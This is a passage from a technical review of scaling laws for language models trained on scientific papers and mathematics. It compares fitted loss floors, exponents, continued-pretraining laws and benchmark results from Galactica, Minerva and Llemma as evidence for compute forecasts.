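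Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, give an expression for this higher floor. For a model that learned the web perfectly and then met scientific papers, it would be

E ≈ H(papers) + KL(papers‖web)

When a model trained on web pages is tested on papers, the irreducible loss E is the entropy of the papers plus the divergence between the two kinds of text. Training on more web pages never removes the divergence. The Direct Approach treats E as the entropy alone, which is wrong whenever the training text and the test text differ.

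The problem is smaller if the training text includes some papers. If papers make up a share w of it, a perfect model of the mixture gives every paper at least w times its true probability. The divergence is then at most −ln w for the whole paper. At a share of 1%, that is 4.6 nats, or under 0.001 nats per token over 5,600 tokens. But the bound only applies to a perfect model, and a real model may learn a rare kind of text slowly.

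On HellaSwag, however, training on Proof-Pile-2 gives worse results than training on FineWeb-Edu. In this test, a model picks the sensible ending to a description of an everyday scene. The fitted loss floor is 2.39 nats for models trained on Proof-Pile-2 and 2.12 for models trained on FineWeb-Edu.

Loss-to-loss prediction also helped less with science questions than with everyday ones. Brandfonbrener and colleagues used it to predict the 3.3-billion-parameter models' loss on correct answers to the science, mathematics and engineering questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Both versions of their method were off by 6.4% on average, compared with 5.9% for a simple curve relating loss to compute. On the everyday questions of HellaSwag, their better version was off by 1.2% and the simple curve by 1.7%.

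### Epoch's forecast with the Harvard laws

The result of the Direct Approach depends considerably on which dataset's scaling law is used. The largest models that Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained had 3.3 billion parameters and used 50.5 billion tokens. For a model of this size trained on FineWeb, the parameter penalty is 1640/(3.3 × 10^9)^0.43 = 0.132 and the data penalty is 4200/(5.05 × 10^10)^0.42 = 0.134, for a reducible loss of 0.27 nats per token. On Proof-Pile-2, the penalties are 0.053 and 0.090, for a total of 0.14. Under the sequential test in Epoch's method, an ideal judge would need about 7 tokens to recognise the output of the FineWeb model and about 12 for the Proof-Pile-2 model.

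Now suppose that the reducible loss must fall to 0.001. Along the compute-optimal line, αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, so the parameter penalty takes up a share β/(α+β) of the total. For Proof-Pile-2, the two penalties are then 0.00046 and 0.00054. Solving each for its resource gives

N = (3770/0.00046)^(1/0.51) ≈ 4 × 10^13 parameters

D = (3590/0.00054)^(1/0.43) ≈ 7 × 10^15 tokens

and C = 6ND comes to about 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP. The same steps for FineWeb give 2.6 × 10^32.

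The table also includes the losses that Epoch's method requires for a 5,600-token paper when the human judge is 53 or 10 times slower than the ideal judge. A required loss of 0.001 corresponds to a judge about 3 times slower.

| Slowdown factor | Reducible loss allowed (nats) | FineWeb, Chinchilla formula (FLOP) | Proof-Pile-2, Chinchilla formula (FLOP) | FineWeb, combined formula (FLOP) | Proof-Pile-2, combined formula (FLOP) |
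|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 0.017 | 5 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^25 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 1 × 10^30 | 1 × 10^28 | 8 × 10^29 | 2 × 10^28 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 3 × 10^32 | 2 × 10^30 | 2 × 10^32 | 3 × 10^30 |

The choice between the two formulas changes each compute requirement by at most a factor of two. Rounding alone could cause a difference that large, because the published exponents have only two decimals. The choice of dataset has a larger effect, with Proof-Pile-2 requiring 30 to 170 times less compute than FineWeb.

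The biggest change comes from using a different team's law. In the 53-fold case, the compute required under the Harvard law for FineWeb, which is also web text, is about 35,000 times less than under the original Chinchilla fit and nearly 400 times less than under the 2024 refit. The refit and the Harvard law differ on how much of the loss is reducible. For a model with 3.3 billion parameters trained on 50.5 billion tokens, the reducible loss is 0.49 nats under the refit and 0.27 under the Harvard law.

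Several differences could explain this. The Chinchilla models were larger, and their text was a mixture. A 512-token window could also raise the floor, because it hides earlier text that a large model could have used. The published fits don't show how much each difference contributes. If a forecaster replaced the Chinchilla law with the Harvard law for Proof-Pile-2, most of the change would come from switching laboratories, so the forecaster would be wrong to credit all of it to science.

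### Why these requirements are not forecasts

With the Proof-Pile-2 law, the requirement is below GPT-4's compute even for Epoch's median judge, yet GPT-4 could not write such papers. This doesn't refute the law, because GPT-4 did not train on Proof-Pile-2 alone. No model could have done so at that scale without repeating text, because the compute-optimal run would need about 10 trillion tokens, or 190 times the whole corpus. For a reducible loss of 0.001, it would need about 130,000 times the corpus.

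The floor is still uncertain, which was already a problem for Epoch's forecast. The two formulas' estimates of the floor, E, differ by 0.01 nats for Proof-Pile-2 and by 0.02 for FineWeb, ten to twenty times the target of 0.001. If the combined formula had the right floor for Proof-Pile-2, a model that the Chinchilla formula places 0.001 above the floor would actually be 0.011 above it. The judge would then need one-eleventh as many tokens to recognise it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call the floor fundamentally difficult to estimate and suspect that errors in it explain most of the cases where their fits fail.

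Ardalani and colleagues give more reason for doubt. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to 299 combinations of training and test text, and in 59% of them the fitted E was below 0.1 nats, which makes no sense as the entropy of text. For web-trained models tested on technical and specialised text, including academic papers, the share was more than 90%. Even in their example where the training and test text matched, E became measurable only once the fit included models of about 2 billion parameters and runs of about 5 billion tokens. The largest models in the Harvard fits had 1.7 billion parameters. Those fits did not produce a near-zero E, so the threshold must vary with the data and the training recipe, but they are close to the range where Ardalani and colleagues could not measure E.

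In their own fits, Ardalani and colleagues calculate a value from word-level statistics, multiply it by 0.05 to bring it into the range of observed losses, and pull E towards the result. This makes their predictions more stable, but it can't supply the entropy of scientific papers to three decimals, because the 0.05 was tuned to models' losses.

Tokenization is another difficulty because mathematics takes more tokens per byte than ordinary prose, even though the Harvard models share a tokenizer. If it took 35% more, as with the Qwen3.8 tokenizer, the loss allowed per token would have to fall in proportion, which would raise the compute required under the Proof-Pile-2 law by a factor of 3.6.

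The 512-token window is the most serious limitation for a forecast about research. A model that sees only 512 tokens at a time can learn that a sentence needs a verb, but not that a lemma on page 7 depends on a definition from page 2. The reported loss is also averaged over all positions in the window, including the first tokens, which the model predicts from almost no context. The fitted E is therefore an estimate of the lowest possible loss on short fragments. A model could reach that loss and still write papers whose conclusions don't follow from their methods, which a judge who reads the whole paper would notice.

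Evidence suggests that longer context keeps lowering the floor. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* found that uncertainty about the next token declines as a power of the context length. But the measurements cover only a few tens of tokens, so they can't show how much of a paper's entropy depends on text several pages back.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested their curves at 20 times the compute used to fit them and found good agreement. That is useful to a developer planning the next model, but the 0.001 target on Proof-Pile-2 lies at more than a billion times the compute of their largest run.

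### Do the exponents depend on the text?

If exponents were the same for all text, a forecaster could take them from the large web experiments and would need only a few small runs to find the coefficients for papers. The exponents in the Harvard fits are fairly similar. Halving the reducible loss takes 17 to 26 times the compute under the Chinchilla formula, depending on the dataset, and 20 to 28 times under the combined one.

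The Harvard fits also show why the earlier check by Hoffmann and colleagues could not settle the matter. Hoffmann and colleagues compared how the best model size grows with compute, and found an exponent of 0.53 on GitHub code and 0.49 on the full training mixture. With the Chinchilla formula, the Harvard fits give 0.45 on code and 0.50 on FineWeb, so the two teams disagree even about whether the exponent is higher on code. With the combined formula, the Harvard exponents are nearly equal, at 0.51 and 0.52. Yet the reducible loss falls faster on code than on FineWeb under both formulas.

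The order of the datasets broadly agrees with Pandey's experiment on artificial languages, in which text that was harder to compress had lower exponents. StarCoder and Proof-Pile-2 have the lowest floors of the six and the steepest decline in reducible loss, while the general web collections have the highest floors and mostly the slowest decline. Six datasets are weak evidence that formal text is easier to learn from, and the differences between them are much smaller than Pandey's.

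Ardalani and colleagues provide the largest body of evidence that exponents change with the training data. They made 23 datasets from one web archive by removing offensive pages, filtering out badly formatted text, deleting duplicates or having a language model rewrite documents. They trained over 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters. Across the twelve filtered datasets with listed exponents, α ranges from 0.34 to 0.43 and β from 0.18 to 0.25. Together, a dataset's two exponents determine how much more compute it takes to halve the reducible loss, which is about 110 times as much on one dataset and 320 times as much on another.

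This spread is wider than that between web pages, mathematics and code in the Harvard fits. If it is real, "web text" has no single exponent to compare with that of papers, and how papers are cleaned could matter as much as their subject. The same results also contradict the idea that the best model size does not depend on the text, since the best ratio of tokens to parameters differed between datasets by a factor of up to 182 at the compute of a current large model.

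Part of the spread in the exponents may come from the fitting process. Across the filtered datasets, A rises with α (a rank correlation of 0.88) and B rises with β (0.96). Noise would produce the same pattern, because raising a coefficient and its exponent together has little effect on the fitted losses in the measured range. Ardalani and colleagues argue that the changes reflect the data, because their stabilised fits show the same trends. This is some evidence, but the stabilised fits use the same training runs and add an assumption about E. A stronger test would be to repeat some of the runs with new random seeds and check whether the fits give similar exponents.

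Mayilvahanan and colleagues address a different weakness of the Harvard study, its reliance on one architecture and one recipe. They compared over 6,000 checkpoints, including models built on Llama, a transformer like most current language models, and Mamba, a different kind of architecture. When models of about 420 million parameters trained on a version of The Pile without copyrighted text, both architectures had a loss of 2.75 nats on held-out text from that dataset. When they trained on FineWeb-Edu instead, the loss on the same held-out text was 3.89 for Llama and 4.02 for Mamba. Changing the training text raised the loss by more than 1 nat, while changing the architecture made a difference of at most 0.13.

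This makes it unlikely that the Harvard differences between datasets are peculiar to one architecture. It doesn't show that exponents vary, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues compare losses with each other, not with compute. They also varied the context from 1,024 to 3,076 tokens and found no meaningful effect on how the losses relate. That is mildly reassuring about short windows, but a longer context could lower both floors without changing how the losses relate, and 3,076 tokens is little more than half the length of Epoch's average paper.

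A theory that predicted exponents from the text itself would avoid some of these fitting problems. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* proposes one for the case where data, rather than model size, limits performance. It starts from the fact that tokens farther apart are more weakly correlated, so a model needs more text to distinguish their correlation from chance. If the correlation between tokens n positions apart shrinks as n^(−b), and the chance fluctuations with P training tokens are about 1/√P, then the longest distance over which the model can learn anything grows as P^(1/(2b)).

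The second quantity is the exponent γ, where the remaining uncertainty about the next token is assumed to fall as n^(−γ) with context length n. Substituting the longest usable distance for n gives a reducible loss that falls as P^(−γ/(2b)). The data exponent is therefore γ/(2b), and both γ and b are properties of the text. The derivation also assumes that the model quickly learns to use all the context within the usable distance, so that this distance is what limits the loss.

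For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, γ is 0.325 and b is 0.88, which predicts an exponent of 0.185. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, γ is 0.265 and b is 0.94, which predicts 0.141. Models trained from scratch on each collection followed the predicted slopes well. But given the stated errors of 0.013 and 0.025, the two predictions are about one and a half standard errors apart, so the experiment is better evidence for the formula than for a difference between the texts. Both predicted exponents are also far below the data exponents of 0.42 to 0.47 in the Harvard fits, which used models trained on much more text.

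Researchers could make the same measurements on arXiv papers with modest resources. Counting pairs of tokens gives b, and a single well-trained model gives γ. Papers would be a hard test of the theory because they refer back to definitions, equations and results over thousands of tokens. On WikiText, the correlations already follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and a different one beyond that, and the prediction uses only the first power law.

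## Continued pretraining on mathematics and science: the D-CPT law and later fits

The Harvard models started from random parameters and trained on one dataset. Most other measurements on mathematics and science use continued pretraining, which starts from a model already trained on general text. This is cheaper, because a laboratory can reuse a model that it could not afford to train. It also avoids a shortage of text, since at 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with fewer than 3 billion parameters from scratch would use up Proof-Pile-2. Google's Minerva and the open models Llemma and DeepSeekMath, all built for mathematics, were made by continued pretraining.

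A model's general training changes both the height and the exponent of the curve fitted to its further training. Suppose the general training was equivalent to 50 billion tokens of Proof-Pile-2, and the data penalty shrinks as D^(−0.43), as in the Harvard fit. For a model trained from scratch, going from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens cuts the penalty by 63%. For the pretrained model, the same increase raises the effective total only from 51 billion to 60 billion, so the penalty falls by 7%. Someone who counted only the new tokens would fit an exponent of about 0.03 instead of 0.43.

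### How much a head start is worth

At OpenAI, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured this head start for computer code. They trained some models on Python from scratch, some after English text, and some after an equal mixture of text and code in other programming languages. For each pretrained model, they worked out how many characters of Python a from-scratch model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss. Subtracting the Python that the pretrained model actually used gives the effective data transferred, D_T, which they fitted with

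D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python used for further training and N is the number of parameters. The exponents describe how the amount of transferred data scales, not how loss scales. For transfer from text to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. With a billion parameters and 10 million characters of Python, the formula gives about 900 million transferred characters, so pretraining has the same effect as making the dataset roughly 90 times larger. With 100 million characters, the transferred amount rises only to 1.4 billion and the multiplier drops to about 15. Because β is about twice α, making the model ten times larger increases the transferred data about as much as using a hundred times more Python.

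When the earlier training included other programming languages, β stayed at 0.38, α fell to 0.096 and k rose to 210,000. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that α reflects how close the two kinds of text are. They guessed that mathematics is further from English than Python is, and that arXiv papers are close to Wikipedia, but they measured neither. Many arXiv papers are about mathematics, so the two guesses conflict on how close the text most relevant here is to ordinary English.

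The formula works only when Python is scarce. When Python was plentiful, the smallest pretrained models did worse than models trained from scratch, even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as a model of that size could use. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification because pretraining seemed to leave the parameters less able to adapt. They did not test whether better training settings would fix the problem, and they thought large models might behave differently.

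### Transfer to new mathematics papers

Barnett, who had hoped that someone would fit a scaling law to scientific papers, later measured transfer to mathematics papers himself. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, took 15 saved checkpoints of Pythia, an open 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on The Pile, and trained each one further on small samples of five kinds of text. One was the LaTeX source of arXiv mathematics papers that appeared after The Pile was assembled. He fitted

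L = (A/p^α + G)/f^β + E

where p is the number of pretraining steps, each of about 2 million tokens, and f is the amount of new text. G is the transfer gap, the part of the penalty that unlimited pretraining would leave in place.

Mathematics papers had the smallest gap of the five, at 0.166. The gap was 0.548 for a cat's genome, 0.595 for the Enron emails, 1.305 for a statistics textbook and 2.570 for an invented encyclopedia. The Pile includes older arXiv papers, which probably helped narrow the gap for mathematics, though it also includes the Enron emails. A small gap doesn't always mean that two kinds of text are similar. Barnett attributes the genome's low value to its unpredictability, which leaves a model little to learn from it.

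For the last checkpoint and the largest sample of mathematics, the fit gives a reducible loss of 0.14 nats. Unlimited pretraining would lower this to 0.11. Halving the 0.14 with more mathematics alone would take over 100,000 times as much text, because β is only 0.059. Neither estimate is safe to use, because the largest sample had only 1,100 tokens, a fifth the length of the average paper in Epoch's forecast, and the 95% interval for G runs from 0.00 to 0.17. At the bottom of that interval, enough pretraining on The Pile would remove the whole reducible loss on new mathematics papers, while at the top most of it would remain. The experiment also used a single model size, so it cannot show how the gap changes as models grow.

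### The D-CPT law

Developers who continue a model's training on one subject usually mix in general text to keep the model from losing its other abilities. Que, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, fitted a formula that includes this mixture. They continued the training of three Qwen1.5 models, with 0.5, 1.8 and 4 billion parameters, on up to 26 billion tokens in nine mixtures, from purely general to purely specialised. The six subjects were mathematics, chemistry, code, law, music and medicine. The mathematics came from the corpus behind Llemma and the chemistry from the preprint server ChemRxiv. The medical text consisted of questions and answers in Chinese, so it is no guide to medical papers. The formula is

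L(N, D, r) = E + A/N^α + B r^η/D^β + C/(r + ε)^γ

D is the total number of new tokens, and r is the share of them from the kind of text on which L is measured. The small constant ε keeps the last term finite when r is zero. Que and colleagues fitted the formula twice for each subject, once to the loss on that subject and once to the loss on general text.

At any fixed share, the formula reduces to the Chinchilla formula with a data coefficient of B r^η and a floor of E + C/(r + ε)^γ. The exponent η is greater than 1, so each additional token lowers the loss more when more of the text is on the subject. The term C/(r + ε)^γ falls as the share rises, and it must fall fast enough that a higher share always lowers the loss.

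This floor cannot be the entropy of the text. The formula implies that a model trained forever on 10% mathematics would stay worse at mathematics than one trained forever on 50%. But a perfect model of the 10% mixture would predict mathematics almost as well as a perfect model of mathematics alone, since the earlier bound for mixtures limits the difference to 0.0004 nats per token over a 5,600-token paper. The C term must therefore describe training of limited length. The formula also gives an infinite loss at D = 0, where the real model has the loss it started with, so it applies only after the first hundred million tokens or so.

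Que and colleagues also fitted the formula to part of their data and predicted the rest. The table gives R² for the loss on each subject.

| Subject | All data used in the fit | Unseen model size | Unseen token counts | Unseen mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.991 | 0.955 | 0.844 | 0.989 |
| Chemistry | 0.992 | 0.971 | 0.963 | 0.991 |
| Code | 0.978 | 0.958 | 0.885 | 0.976 |
| Law | 0.985 | 0.951 | 0.981 | 0.986 |
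| Music | 0.973 | 0.913 | 0.901 | 0.929 |
| Medicine | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.901 | 0.959 |

The formula predicts new mixtures well but is weakest for mathematics at unseen token counts. A simpler version without r^η scored 0.964 there. Que and colleagues chose their formula for its results across all six subjects, so the simpler version might be better for predicting only how mathematics scales with more text.

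Because D excludes the original training, the law's optimal models are also unusually large. When legal text makes up half the training data and the budget is 5 × 10^19 FLOP, the fitted optimum is a 15.5-billion-parameter model trained on 0.54 billion tokens, or about 0.03 tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20. In a test at this budget, a 14-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 1.31, compared with 1.49 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model. The larger model does better because the budget excludes the compute used for its earlier training, so the result doesn't mean that specialised text needs larger models.

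Fitting the law took about 150,000 hours on one A100, a data-centre processor. To make it cheaper for a new subject, Que and colleagues added a term F/K^μ, where K is a learnability coefficient computed from a short run:

K = w₁/k₁ + w₂k₂

K is calculated from k₁, the loss after 1,000 training steps, and k₂, the drop in loss over the first 5,000. The weights on these, w₁ and w₂, come from subjects already studied, so fitting a new subject takes about 1% of the usual compute. A fit to four subjects predicted the loss on two others with an average R² of 0.86. But K only moves the curve up or down. The exponents are the same for every subject by construction, so the method can't show whether mathematics or chemistry has an exponent of its own.

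### A mixture for chemistry, and forgetting

Suppose a developer wants the 1.8-billion-parameter model to learn chemistry from 10 billion tokens and will accept at most a 3% rise in its loss on general text, from 2.8602 to 2.9460 nats. A larger share of chemistry in the mix lowers the chemistry loss but raises the general loss, so the best choice is the largest share that stays within the limit. Que and colleagues solved the fitted law for this share and got 0.924, or 9.24 billion tokens of chemistry and 0.76 billion of general text.

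| Loss after training | Predicted (nats) | Measured (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| General text | 2.9458 | 2.9445 |
| Chemistry | 1.7284 | 1.7291 |

Both predictions are within 0.0015 nats of the measured loss, which is about as accurate as a developer could need. But the model size and the number of tokens both lie inside the range of the experiments, so the test shows only that the law interpolates well.

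The 3% limit restricts forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during later training. If the mixture contains too little general text, forgetting continues throughout training. When the 1.8-billion-parameter model was trained on legal text, its general loss kept rising with more tokens if general text made up 5% of the mixture or less. The D-CPT formula can't reproduce this, because its data term always shrinks as D grows. Que and colleagues placed the turning point between 0 and 10% general text for all six subjects but could not locate it precisely. The chemistry mixture, with 7.6% general text, may be close to it.

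When the supply of specialised text is fixed, the best mixture also includes some general text. With 5 billion tokens of music and the same model, the law's predicted best share of music was 0.732, and the measured music loss was lowest at that share among the ten tried. The differences were small, with losses ranging from 0.731 nats at the best share to 0.750 at the worst.

### When the first training was longer

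All the starting models in the D-CPT study came from one family, so its exponents may belong to Qwen1.5 as much as to chemistry or law. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, varied the length of the first training instead. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on web pages and continued the training on code or on OpenWebMath, the mathematical web pages in Proof-Pile-2. With D₁ tokens in the first stage and D₂ in the second, the loss followed

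L = E + A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ ln D₁)

A longer first stage gives the model a better start, through D₁^(−α₁), but also reduces the exponent on the new text to α₂ − α₃ ln D₁. Liew and Kato call this saturation. For mathematics and a 0.1-billion-parameter model, their formula had a typical error of 0.0017 when predicting runs left out of the fit. The error was 0.0031 without the α₃ term and 0.0033 with a formula of the kind Barnett used.

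Liew and Kato estimate that the exponent would reach zero only after about 10^17 first-stage tokens, and they expect the law to fail well before that. If that figure were exact, a model pretrained on 10 trillion tokens would have an exponent on new mathematics only four-sevenths as large as one pretrained on 10 billion. This extrapolates far beyond the models the study trained, but it shows that an exponent measured on a lightly trained checkpoint could be much too high for a heavily trained one.

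The head start alone should cause some saturation, as in the earlier example of 50 billion tokens. A model that already knows much of the mathematics gains less from each new page, even if it learns as readily as before. If this were the only cause, the curves for short and long first stages would approach each other but never cross. In Liew and Kato's formula, the curves cross at ln D₂ = α₁/α₃, after which a longer first stage leaves the model worse off. To look for a crossing, Liew and Kato doubled the depth of a 15-million-parameter model and trained it further on web text, up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter. Random variation between runs was too large to determine whether the curves crossed.

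They also have evidence that long training makes a model harder to teach. Models with a longer first stage had larger gradients, the corrections computed at each step, which suggests that optimisation was harder. When they enlarged a 0.5-billion-parameter model to 1 billion and continued its training on web text, a 1-billion model trained from scratch eventually overtook it. Together with the ossification that Hernandez and colleagues saw in small models, these results make it plausible that long training does some harm. But none of these studies has shown that more web text makes a large model worse at learning mathematics.

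Goffinet, Bergsma and colleagues (2025), in *PTPP-Aware Adaptation Scaling Laws*, tested whether the effect of the first stage can be predicted. They pretrained models of up to 8.1 billion parameters on English and Arabic and continued the training on French. After fitting their formulas to models pretrained on 15 and 31 tokens per parameter, they predicted the French loss of models pretrained on 279. Their best formula was off by 0.7% on average, while a D-CPT formula that ignored the length of pretraining was off by 3.4%. In the best formula, longer pretraining lowers the floor and also reduces the exponent on new tokens to

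β_eff = β × (1 − λ P^ζ/(1 + P^ζ))

where P is the number of pretraining tokens per parameter. The fraction never exceeds 1, so the exponent can't fall below β(1 − λ). In Liew and Kato's formula it falls without limit. The two would disagree most about models with very long pretraining, which includes the ones that forecasters care about, and French is a poor test of which formula suits scientific papers.

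Goffinet and colleagues also used their fits to plan a run for an 8.1-billion-parameter model. They calculated that training on 72 billion new tokens, 34% of them English and Arabic, would take the least compute to bring the French loss down to 1.8 nats with at most 2% forgetting. They point out that earlier forgetting laws, including Bethune and others' 2025 law, assume a fixed amount of pretraining. An estimate of forgetting made on one checkpoint may therefore be wrong for a later one.

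### Which papers, and which training settings

The formulas so far treat all tokens on a subject as equal. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity-Aware Data Scaling Law*, dropped this assumption for medical text from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. They used perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. They drew many subsets of the text, calculated the mean μ and variance σ of perplexity in each under the starting model, and fitted

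L = E + D_c/(μ^(α₀ + α₁σ) × σ^(β₀ + β₁μ) × D^(α_D))

to two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. The best subsets had intermediate values of both μ and σ. Text that the model already predicts well has little to teach it, and text with very high perplexity is often noise. A tenth of the subsets, left out of the fit, fell close to the fitted curve, but they came from the same pool of PubMed text.

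The result fits Ardalani and colleagues' finding that filtering a web archive changes its scaling exponents. A forecaster can't just count the tokens in existing biomedical papers, because two samples of the same size can lower the loss by different amounts. Perplexity is also a crude guide to which papers are worth reading. It can be high because a paper reports something new or because a program garbled a table when extracting the text.

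Training settings can bend a fitted curve too. Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training*, looked for the best learning rate and batch size (the amount of text per update) on a mixture of 55 billion tokens. General text made up 45 billion of these, OpenWebMath 5 billion and code another 5 billion. They first trained models of 100 and 500 million parameters on the mixture from scratch and fitted a curve of loss against compute:

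L(C) = L₀ + αC^(−γ)

They then measured the starting loss of a larger, already trained model and solved the curve for C. This gives the model's equivalent pretraining compute, the amount that would produce the same loss if all training had been on the new mixture. They added the compute planned for continued pretraining and predicted the settings from the total.

An 8-billion-parameter model that had trained on 6 trillion tokens started continued pretraining with a loss of 2.08, which on the curve is equivalent to 7.0 × 10^20 FLOP. By the 6ND rule, its original pretraining had taken about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, about 400 times as much. The difference does not mean that only one part in 400 of the original training carried over, because the model was far from compute-optimal, at 750 tokens per parameter, and the curve came from much smaller models.

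The method also assumes that the starting loss determines a model's position on a single curve. This conflicts with Liew and Kato's finding that two models with the same loss can improve at different rates because one had a longer first stage. Zhou and colleagues tested their predicted settings, but this only weakly tests the assumption. With the predicted learning rate of 5 × 10^(−5), the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 51.3 on a set of benchmarks. A rate of 3 × 10^(−5) gave 51.0, so a somewhat inaccurate prediction would have produced a similar score. A rate of 5 × 10^(−4) gave 47.6, with a particularly large drop in mathematical reasoning. Zhou and colleagues also measured one loss for the whole mixture, so their curve is not a scaling law for mathematics.

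### What this means for frontier models

Frontier developers include mathematics and papers in the main training run, so general training does not end at a clear point before scientific training begins, and D₁ and D₂ have no clear values. Papers are also a small share of the text, and the D-CPT formula works worst for small shares. After the main run, a developer may have little unseen scientific text left to add, and none of these laws was built for text that the model has already been trained on.

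One check by Hernandez and colleagues comes closer to this situation. They worried that stray Python in their English text, rather than transfer from English, explained how well their models predicted code. The larger models performed as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text, so the researchers added that much. If stray code had been the whole explanation, the effective amount of Python should have doubled, but it rose 4.5-fold. If papers behave similarly, a small share of them in a large web corpus could have the effect of several times as many papers, and an estimate based only on the number of scientific tokens would be too pessimistic. But this was one experiment on code, with models of at most about a billion parameters.

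The fitted curves are useful for local decisions, such as whether to train an existing model on another 10 billion tokens of chemistry. But the D-CPT law cannot supply the reducible loss that the Direct Approach requires. The law's E is what remains after subtracting a penalty for the mixture, and its N term combines the size of each Qwen model with what that model had learned before the experiment. Using its coefficients in Epoch's formula would therefore give a compute estimate that omits nearly all the compute.

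A developer could make a more direct measurement without continued pretraining by saving checkpoints during the main runs of several models of different sizes and scoring each checkpoint on papers published after the training text was collected. Barnett had new mathematics papers and the checkpoints for one size of Pythia, and the suite includes other sizes trained on the same text.

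## Models trained on scientific papers: Galactica, Minerva, Llemma and DeepSeekMath

The laws described so far predict loss, but forecasters also need to know what abilities a model gains from training on scientific papers. Between 2022 and 2024, four teams trained models on papers and published the share of problems each model solved. Current models score far higher, so these results are now useful mainly for comparing the effects of model size and training text.

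### Galactica: five sizes on one corpus

Meta designed Galactica to store scientific knowledge and reason with it (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, *Galactica*, 2022). The team trained five models from scratch, with 125 million to 120 billion parameters, on a corpus of 106 billion tokens. 48 million papers supplied 83% of the tokens. Most of the rest came from code, reference works and databases, and only 1% came from filtered web pages. Each model processed about 450 billion tokens, or four and a quarter passes over the corpus.

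Galactica's loss on held-out text kept falling through four passes over the training corpus at every model size. The 120-billion-parameter model began to overfit at the start of the fifth pass, when its held-out loss started to rise, and the team stopped training there. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the models could learn more from each token either because the documents were well chosen or because scientific text is unusual. They left open which explanation is right, and training on an equally well-chosen corpus on other subjects would help to settle it.

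They also tested how much each model had memorized. In one test, the model had to write each of 434 equations in LaTeX, given its name. In others, it had to complete chemical reactions or supply biomedical facts.

| Parameters | Training tokens per parameter | Equations | Chemical reactions | Biomedical facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 3,600 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| 1.3 billion | 346 | 20.5% | 14.4% | 7.2% |
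| 6.7 billion | 67 | 41.7% | 26.4% | 7.9% |
| 30 billion | 15 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 6.9% |
| 120 billion | 3.8 | 68.2% | 43.1% | 8.0% |

BLOOM, a general model with 176 billion parameters, recalled 21.4% of the equations, about half as many as the Galactica model with 6.7 billion parameters. A model can learn what scientists write down by training on a scientific corpus. But BLOOM scored 9.7% on the biomedical facts, higher than every Galactica model. Taylor and colleagues suspect that their wording of those questions made them hard for all the models.

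The largest Galactica model also solved 20.4% of MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems. PaLM, a general model from Google with 540 billion parameters, solved 8.8%. This difference can't be attributed to papers alone, because the Galactica corpus also included textbooks and thousands of worked mathematics problems, including the GSM8K training problems. All five Galactica models were trained on the same mixture, so the results don't show what each part contributed.

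### Minerva: papers and web pages together

Minerva is PaLM with further training on technical text. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, collected 21 billion tokens of arXiv papers and 17.5 billion tokens of web pages containing mathematics. They took care to keep the formulas intact when they removed the web pages' formatting code. Papers and mathematical web pages each supplied 47.5% of the new training text, and general text made up the other 5%.

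| Parameters | New training tokens | MATH, PaLM | MATH, Minerva | GSM8K, PaLM | GSM8K, Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 164 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 4.1% | 16.2% |
| 62 billion | 109 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 33.0% | 52.4% |
| 540 billion | 26 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 56.5% | 58.8% |

When the largest Minerva model answered each MATH problem 64 times and gave its most common answer, it scored 50.3%, far above what forecasters had predicted for 2022.

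On MATH, the smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM, so the technical text helped more than a 60-fold increase in parameters. On GSM8K, whose problems are in everyday language, the smallest Minerva solved only half as many problems as the middle-sized PaLM. Some of the gain on MATH may come from learning how to write a solution, since MATH solutions, like the papers, are written in LaTeX. Further training on MATH's practice problems improved PaLM significantly but didn't improve Minerva. Lewkowycz and colleagues take this as a sign that such training adds less when the earlier training text is good and varied.

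The scores count only final answers. Lewkowycz and colleagues read a sample of solutions from the 62-billion-parameter model and estimated that 8% of its correct answers came from incomplete or incorrect reasoning, rising to 30% for the hardest problems. They found little evidence of memorisation. When they changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems that the model had solved, its accuracy did not consistently drop.

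None of the main experiments trained a model on papers without web pages, or the reverse, so Minerva's gains could have come from either source. This is the most important gap in the evidence for a forecast about papers.

### Llemma: an open version of the recipe

Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Llemma*, used a similar method with data and models that anyone can download. They built Proof-Pile-2, the corpus behind the Harvard law for mathematics and papers, and used it for 95% of the further training of Code Llama, Meta's programming model. The 7-billion-parameter version was due to train on 200 billion tokens, but numerical errors ended its run after 42,000 of the 48,000 planned steps. The 34-billion-parameter version trained on 50 billion tokens.

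The smaller model's score on MATH rose from 4.5% to 18.0% and the larger one's from 12.2% to 25.0%. On GSM8K, the smaller model's score rose from 10.5% to 36.4% and the larger one's from 29.6% to 51.5%.

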